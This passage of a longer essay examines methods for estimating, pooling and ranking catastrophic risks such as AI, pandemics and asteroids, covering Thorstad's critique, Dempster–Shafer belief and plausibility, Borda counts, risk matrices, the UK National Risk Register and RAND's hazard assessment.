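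Using this adjustment against AI's place in the rankings has two problems. First, it depends on the prior, which is what people disagree about. A minister who began at 10% for AI would not adjust it. Second, a p(doom) is supposed to be a degree of belief that already takes the expert's prior into account, unlike a raw measurement from a trial. If experts have reasoned well, the minister would be discounting their estimates a second time. In practice, many experts probably don't account for their priors carefully, and the people who publish estimates are often those with the highest ones, so some discount seems justified, though I would not try to calculate it precisely.

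Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* that the curse also matters less when the options really are far apart. It might explain why AI ranks above engineered pandemics in Ord's table, but it is unlikely to explain why AI ranks above asteroids. The minister can't escape the curse by avoiding numbers. titotal points out that a funder who goes by gut feeling is still ranking options using estimates with errors, probably larger ones. If she funds whichever hazard experts describe most alarmingly, she has the same problem and no formula for correcting it.

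### Whether a factor of ten matters

Ord thinks people exaggerate the importance of disagreements about AI risk. In *The Precipice*, he imagines a reader who puts the risk at 1 in 100, while his own estimate is 1 in 10. He says it doesn't take much evidence to move someone between these estimates, and that an existential risk of either size would be a key global priority. The arithmetic supports his first claim, since two independent pieces of evidence would be enough if each were 3.3 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

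A reader of Richard Hanania's newsletter similarly argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. The reader thought governments should try to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude in either case.

This is convincing for cheap policies. If testing AI models before release costs little, it is worth doing whether the risk of extinction is 2% or 17%. But suppose a long pause in AI development would halve that risk and delay medical advances that would have saved 200 million lives. At 17%, the pause averts 680 million expected deaths, so it is worth doing. At 2%, it averts 80 million, so it isn't. The break-even point is 5%. The two figures lead to the same decision only if the break-even point lies outside the range between them, as it does when a policy is cheap enough.

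The factor also matters when funds are limited. If the 10% risk in the table above were really 1%, spending the budget on the other hazard would remove 20 times as much probability as spending it on this one, instead of twice as much. *Critical review of The Precipice* gives this as a reason to want accurate estimates, since people use them to decide where to put effort and resources. It adds that exaggerated figures make the public less likely to believe people who warn about real dangers.

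Claims that we live in a uniquely dangerous period depend on the size of the risk too. Ord puts the total risk this century at 1 in 6 and the natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which makes this century about 1,700 times as dangerous as one with only natural risk. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, which would make it about 100 times as dangerous. Either figure would make the century unusual, but a government would have much less reason to adopt emergency powers or halt research if the risk were 1%.

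### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

These calculations counted only people alive today. Counting future generations as well lowers the break-even point for the pause almost to zero. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a future in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which comes to about 10¹⁶ lives. If those lives count, halving the risk is worth 200 million lives today as long as the risk is above 1 in 25 million.

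This helps explain why some people don't care whether the risk is 2% or 17%. The argument also worries many philosophers because it works for nearly any danger anyone can describe. Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. The reasoning resembles that of Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God because an infinite reward, even an unlikely one, outweighs any finite loss. Philosophers often call it fanaticism to let a tiny chance of a vast gain outweigh everything else.

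Defenders of work on AI risk can reply that their case doesn't depend on counting future lives. 80,000 Hours thinks that, if transformative AI could arrive as soon as 2030, risks from AI and pandemics would plausibly remain its top problems even if it ignored future generations and animals. We can check this against the budget above, which averted 80,000 expected deaths by cutting a 10% risk. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, the AI budget would be a better use of money than bed nets if it were less than $400 million. If the risk were 1%, the limit would be $40 million, so the factor of ten matters again when we don't count future lives.

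Another response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Thorstad (2023) lists the philosophers Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith among those who defend such thresholds. One difficulty is deciding which probability to compare with the threshold. A 10% chance of catastrophe is not tiny, but the 1 in 100,000 chance that one budget prevents it might be. A thousand such budgets could together lower the risk by one percentage point, so a minister who applied the rule to each one would refuse every part of a programme that she would accept as a whole.

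The correction for the optimizer's curse offers a third answer, because it discounts the most speculative claims most heavily. In titotal's formula, multiplying the spread of errors by ten eventually divides the weight given to an estimate by about a hundred. But the weight depends on the ratio between the spread of errors and the spread of true values. If preventing extinction really could be worth millions of times as much as other projects, the true values are also very spread out, and the formula discounts the estimate much less.

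### Thorstad's criticism

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks that many leading estimates of existential risk are too high. He has written a long series of blog posts about this, including *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, which examines Ord's argument about biological risk. More surprisingly, he also claims that a high estimate, even if correct, can weaken the case for reducing the risk.

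He develops it in *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023), starting from a simple model that he credits to Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r) ÷ r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, because humanity would probably die out soon. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

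Suppose a government cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and can't affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v ÷ r, which is this century's value plus the expected value of later centuries. Multiplying the two gives f × v, so the risk cancels out. Halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk, and both are worth half a century of human life. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2% than when it is 20%.

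Thorstad also considers cases where future centuries become more valuable as the population and its welfare grow. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in multiples of the present century's value. The growth results are his, and the last row applies his formula for a temporary period of danger to invented numbers.

| Assumption about the future | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
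|---|---|---|---|
| Every century equally valuable | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value grows steadily | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Value grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Equal value, but risk falls to 1 in 10,000 after two centuries | 160 | 20 | 2 |

The value of reducing one risk in a table of hazards can depend on the size of the others. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%. In their most favourable model, this costs between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved, but the model leaves out the other ways humanity could end. With a total risk of 20% per century, Thorstad gets $50 to $200. If the spending reduces risk only in the present century, he gets $250 to $1,000 at that total risk and $13 to $50 at a total risk of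 1%. The benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100. So, on these assumptions, someone who raises her estimate of the risk from AI should become less willing to pay for protection against pandemics, even though her estimate for pandemics hasn't changed.

He has a related complaint about Bostrom's calculation. Bostrom applies his millionth of a percentage point to humanity's chance of surviving all ten million centuries, which makes it a bigger change than it sounds. For humanity to have even that chance, the risk would have to fall to about two in a million per century, around 100,000 times below the 15–20% that many people who share Bostrom's concerns assign to this century.

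The argument is weaker for a minister who cares mainly about people alive today. Halving a 20% risk averts 800 million expected deaths among them, while halving a 2% risk averts 80 million. The two reductions are equally valuable in Thorstad's model only because he also counts the value of later centuries, which is smaller when the risk stays high.

People who do care about the distant future usually reply that the risk won't stay high. On this view, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. The last row of the table shows how much the value of reducing risk depends on the length of that period. A 10% reduction in a 20% risk is worth 160 centuries if the danger ends after two centuries, but only about three if it lasts twenty. When the danger ends after two centuries, the reduction is also worth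 more if the risk is high, as one would expect.

Thorstad thinks the evidence for the hypothesis is weak, but a funder doesn't need to be confident in the hypothesis for it to matter. If she gives the two-century version a 10% chance, it adds about 16 centuries to the expected value of the reduction, far more than the 0.1 centuries she gets from constant risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give survival for a billion years either a very high or a very low probability. The reply concludes that people who care about the far future don't have to rely on tiny probabilities. That seems right if the hypothesis deserves a probability of about 10%, but if it deserves one in a million, a tiny probability would again decide the funder's priorities.

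## Pooling and ranking without a single probability

Experts can give several numbers that separate what they know from what they don't, instead of a single percentage or a vague phrase. They can also rank hazards without saying how likely any of them is, and governments often sort hazards into broad bands. A minister can pool or rank risks with any of these methods, so the arguments for a single percentage depend on what she would lose by using one of them instead.

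### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that one percentage mixes two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance. The side a die lands on is random, but if you have never looked at the die, you are also ignorant of what is on its sides. Lohn thinks ignorance dominates in questions about AI catastrophe and that probability handles it badly.

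Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You are sure of only one star, so the evidence for rolling a star amounts to 1/6, or 17%. Lohn calls this belief, which is different from the "degree of belief" that a probability expresses. Every side except the two blanks could have a star, so the plausibility of rolling one is 4/6, or 67%. Someone who wanted a probability might say 33%, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

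Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1:

C (certainty of catastrophe) + N (certainty of no catastrophe) + I (ignorance) = 1.

Belief is C and plausibility is C + I. For the die, the three numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If nothing is unknown, belief and plausibility both equal the probability.

This approach, called Dempster–Shafer theory, suits cases where we know more about a source than about the event. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, the jury has 80% belief in his guilt. The other 20% is not evidence of his innocence, since an unreliable witness can still be right.

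Lohn applies this to Karger's project, in which the worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%. Lohn turns three numbers into a probability by dividing C by C + N, so an expert could reach 25% with (0.25, 0.75, 0) or with (0.001, 0.003, 0.996). The first expert has no ignorance. The second has almost no evidence either way, and for her a catastrophe is 99.7% plausible. A minister who hears "25%" can't tell these experts apart.

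The sceptics' figure was 0.1%, which is 250 times lower. Lohn shows that the two groups could still have had the same belief:

| | C (belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Worried group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 99.9% | 25% |

On these numbers, the groups agree about the case for catastrophe, but the sceptics see a strong case against it and the worried group sees almost none. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups actually thought this. He expects that their beliefs did differ, because the worried participants were swayed by the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, and the sceptics by the slowness of most sweeping changes.

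The example also depends heavily on how Lohn converts three numbers into one. His formula leaves out I. Another common method splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which would give the sceptics 25% and the worried group 50%, a gap of a factor of two instead of 250. Lohn is right that one percentage can hide a lot, but nobody can work out an expert's three numbers from a published percentage without asking her.

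### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. To combine their views, Lohn's method splits each into belief in catastrophe, belief in no catastrophe, and ignorance, then multiplies each part of A's view by each part of B's. A product counts towards catastrophe if both parts are belief in catastrophe, or if one is and the other is ignorance. It counts as conflict if one part is belief in catastrophe and the other is belief in no catastrophe.

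The result depends on what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%. If they meant "I don't know", the only part of the total that doesn't support catastrophe is the part where both are ignorant, 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Their combined belief in catastrophe is 0.32, higher than either expert's own, and its plausibility is 1 because neither has evidence against it.

If they meant "I am certain it won't happen", then their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, which two popular rules handle differently. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so belief stays at 0.03 and plausibility rises to 0.32.

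Lohn's third case is a compromise, in which the analyst thinks the experts are certain of their figures but that each is only 30% reliable.

| What the rest of each answer means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty, but experts are 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
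| Certainty, but experts are 30% reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The experts said 15% and 20% in every row. Dempster's rule gives 0.042, which is also what Bayes' theorem gives for two people who both started at 50% and then saw separate evidence. So in this case the rule still has the problem of the prior, because it builds in one of 50%, which few people would choose for the end of humanity.

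Both rules assume that the experts' evidence is independent. For experts who have read the same papers, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, the method behind the geometric mean of odds, and with 30% reliability this gives a belief of 0.052. (He explains its external Bayesianity as meaning that the order of combining experts doesn't matter, but the term refers to updating on evidence before or after pooling.)

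### What the extra numbers can't do

Lohn acknowledges that different rules give different answers, that no rule is always best, and that some answers are paradoxical. The best-known paradox comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that he has concussion, and each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards everything they disagree about, which leaves only the tumour, so the combined result is certainty in a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely.

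He also accepts that experts who state a belief and a plausibility are still trying "to quantify the unknowable". Their numbers might be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities, or more accurate, if it is easier to judge how reliable a source is than whether its claim is true. He cares less about accuracy than about helping people think and talk about risk more clearly. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, and also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

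So Lohn's proposal doesn't help an expert who would rather say "a serious risk", because she would have to give two numbers instead of one (the third follows from the other two). It does challenge the assumption that one number is enough.

Ranges of belief and plausibility can also make hazards hard to rank. Suppose the minister takes the last two rows of the table as her view of AI, with a range of about 8% to 58%. For large asteroid impacts, where ignorance is small, belief and plausibility would both be around one in a million, so AI clearly ranks higher. But if engineered pandemics had a range of 3% to 40% (an invented figure), the ranges would overlap and she could not rank the two. The evidence may not justify a ranking, but she still has to divide her budget.

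If she ranked by plausibility alone, a new worry with no evidence on either side would top the list, because a hazard nobody has studied has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. Lohn notes that ignorance about AI could produce "alarmingly large" plausibilities that motivate more aggressive policy. He considers this an advantage of his method, though a sceptic would see it as a flaw.

### Ranking hazards and tallying the ranks

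Experts can also compare hazards without numbers. PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* describes a study of solar flares, pandemics, supervolcanoes and AI that concluded AI most likely poses the highest catastrophic and existential risk of the four. Premise 2, which holds that nobody can compare verbal assessments across hazards, is false as stated, because "AI is more dangerous than a supervolcano" is a verbal assessment that compares two hazards.

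To pool such comparisons, a researcher can ask each expert to rank the hazards, give points for each place, and add up the points. With three hazards, first place might earn two points, second place one and last place none. This method is called the Borda count.

Ranks have some advantages over percentages. If one expert's estimates are all ten times as high as a colleague's, their rankings are identical, so people who worry about everything have no extra influence. An expert who thinks a risk is zero puts it last, whereas a single estimate of zero makes a geometric mean of odds zero. Experts also don't have to decide whether to answer in percentages or as "1 in X".

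But a ranking doesn't show how far apart two hazards are. In Ord's table, AI is one place above engineered pandemics and supervolcanoes are one place above asteroids, but AI is three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe, while supervolcanoes are a hundred times as likely as asteroids. A ranking also omits the absolute level of risk, since someone who thinks humanity will probably die out this century can rank the hazards in the same order as someone who thinks they are all negligible.

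To divide her budget, the minister needs to know the size of the gap. Otherwise she can't tell how much more her money must achieve against a lower-ranked risk to be worth spending there.

Tallies also have a fault that averages of probabilities avoid. Suppose three of five experts rank AI first, nuclear war second and engineered pandemics last, while the other two rank nuclear war first, pandemics second and AI last.

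| | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points with all three hazards | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Points without pandemics | 3 | 2 | |

If a researcher gives each hazard points for its place in every expert's ranking, nuclear war can win with pandemics on the list, and AI can win if the researcher drops pandemics, even though no expert has changed her mind and nobody ranked pandemics first. Researchers could instead compare hazards in pairs by majority vote, but with just three experts, AI can beat nuclear war, nuclear war can beat pandemics and pandemics can beat AI. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of combining rankings of three or more options must break at least one of a short list of reasonable conditions. When a researcher pools probabilities hazard by hazard, the figure for AI depends only on what the experts said about AI, so removing pandemics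 can't change it.

Pooling ranks also requires the same experts to judge every hazard, because ranks from a panel that knows only about AI can't be combined with ranks from a panel that knows only about nuclear weapons. Rankings are also hard to check afterwards. The World Economic Forum surveys more than 900 experts for its annual report on global risks, according to the World Academy of Art and Science, but the Forum's managing director writes in the preface to *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) that the report does not offer predictions.

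### Risk matrices

Emergency planners often use a risk matrix, which is something between a ranking and a probability. It is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other. Planners put each hazard in a square, and the colour of the square shows how serious the hazard is.

Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), which covers an English county, has five likelihood bands and five impact bands. The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Seven risks share one of the middle squares. The three middle likelihood bands each span a factor of about five, so if the impact bands are as wide, the expected harm from two risks in the same square could differ by a factor of 25.

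The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved in 2008 that the squares need not even be in the right order. A grid of four squares is enough to show this. Likelihood and impact each run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. A hazard is rated "high" if both figures are above 0.5, "medium" if one is, and "low" if neither is. Suppose also that worse hazards are rarer, with likelihood and impact always adding up to 0.75.

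| Likelihood | Impact | Rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | Medium | 0.09 |

On this line, every "low" hazard has an expected harm of at least 0.125, and every "medium" hazard has less. The matrix therefore puts every pair of a "low" and a "medium" hazard in the wrong order, so a minister would do better choosing between them at random.

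Cox's result doesn't show that every matrix is this bad. If the likelier hazards were also the more harmful ones, the ratings would mostly be right. But big disasters tend to be rarer than small ones, so a list of catastrophes would naturally have the opposite pattern.

The ends of the scale cause another problem for catastrophic risks. Ord puts the existential risk over a century at 0.1% from nuclear war and one in a million from asteroids, and both would go in Staffordshire's lowest likelihood band. The highest impact band covers everything above its threshold, including human extinction. NATO's scale of words has the same problem with rare events. The fix for both scales is narrower bands, which are closer to numbers.

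### The UK's National Risk Register

The UK government first published its National Risk Register in 2008. The register is the public version of a classified assessment, and it presents its main risks in a matrix. According to the Cabinet Office, the assessment for the 2023 edition drew on hundreds of experts and 25,000 pieces of data.

The National Risk Register has included AI since at least 2023, but as a "chronic" risk, separate from the "acute" risks on its main list. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* explains that the government began to separate chronic risks, including AI and climate change, after a review by the Royal Academy of Engineering. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* (2025), a minister defined acute risks as discrete events that need an emergency response and are likely to occur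 within two to five years.

The BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK* reported that the 2023 edition warned AI could spread harmful misinformation or reduce the country's economic competitiveness. Neither is close to what people mean by p(doom). In February 2026, someone asked the government whether the next register would include scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that the 2025 edition already referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk. He also pointed to the government's separate study of 26 such risks, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025).

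The newest edition of the National Risk Register was published in July 2026 with seven new risks. In *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, the Cabinet Office lists cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems among them, and links these to the rapid spread of AI. It also calls the register a planning tool, not a prediction. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) reports that a pandemic and the loss of drinking water came out as the most severe risks.

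A reader therefore can't use the register to compare an AI catastrophe with a pandemic. That may be reasonable, because the register is for people planning for emergencies in the next few years, and most forecasters think an AI catastrophe is unlikely over that period. The tournament superforecasters' figure for 2030 would put it in Staffordshire's lowest likelihood band. Treating AI as something that makes other disasters more likely also avoids counting an AI-assisted cyber attack twice.

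A reader could mistake the matrix for a list of priorities and conclude that AI is a lesser problem because it isn't there. The government doesn't seem to make this mistake. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government announced measures including preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

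In 2022, the US Congress required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of six hazards, including AI. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues at the think tank RAND carried out the assessment, published as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024). (This is Anu Narayanan, not the Arvind Narayanan who criticises AI risk probabilities.) The team needed a way to compare the hazards and chose not to rely mainly on probabilities.

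| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid or comet | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that such eruptions happen, less clear what they do globally |
| Warming above 4°C | Less than 1% | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood |
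| Pandemic | No figure | Strong for natural pandemics, little for engineered ones |
| AI | No figure, "deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

They give two reasons. There is too little evidence to support a probability for several of the hazards, and they doubt that even a structured survey of experts would help with the newest ones. The hazards also arise from very different processes, so a comparison based mainly on probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

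Instead, they asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could happen, what it would do, how good the evidence is and what people could do about it. They considered deaths as well as damage to ecosystems, economies, governments and people's ability to live well. Then they placed the hazards on a chart with the geographic extent of the harm on one axis and the quality of the evidence on the other. Small asteroids are in the corner for regional harm and good evidence, where ordinary emergency plans are enough. Unaligned artificial general intelligence is in the opposite corner, where they recommend international cooperation, planning for a wide range of scenarios and testing strategies against all of them.

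This sorts hazards by the kind of response they need, and a probability is not much use for that. An asteroid and an engineered pandemic might be equally likely and still call for different work. Willis and colleagues also list what could reduce each risk, which a table of probabilities leaves out. They know of no credible way to make a supereruption less likely. For AI, they list safer design, human oversight and a pause in development, but leave the row on response and recovery empty because nobody knows what the disaster would look like.

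But the method doesn't determine how much to spend. By the figures in the table, a supereruption is more than 600 times as likely as a large impact, and the minister can weigh that against what each would destroy and what her money could prevent. She can't do the same when the AI risk is described only as "deeply uncertain", so she would have to supply her own probability for AI to divide money between AI and asteroids.
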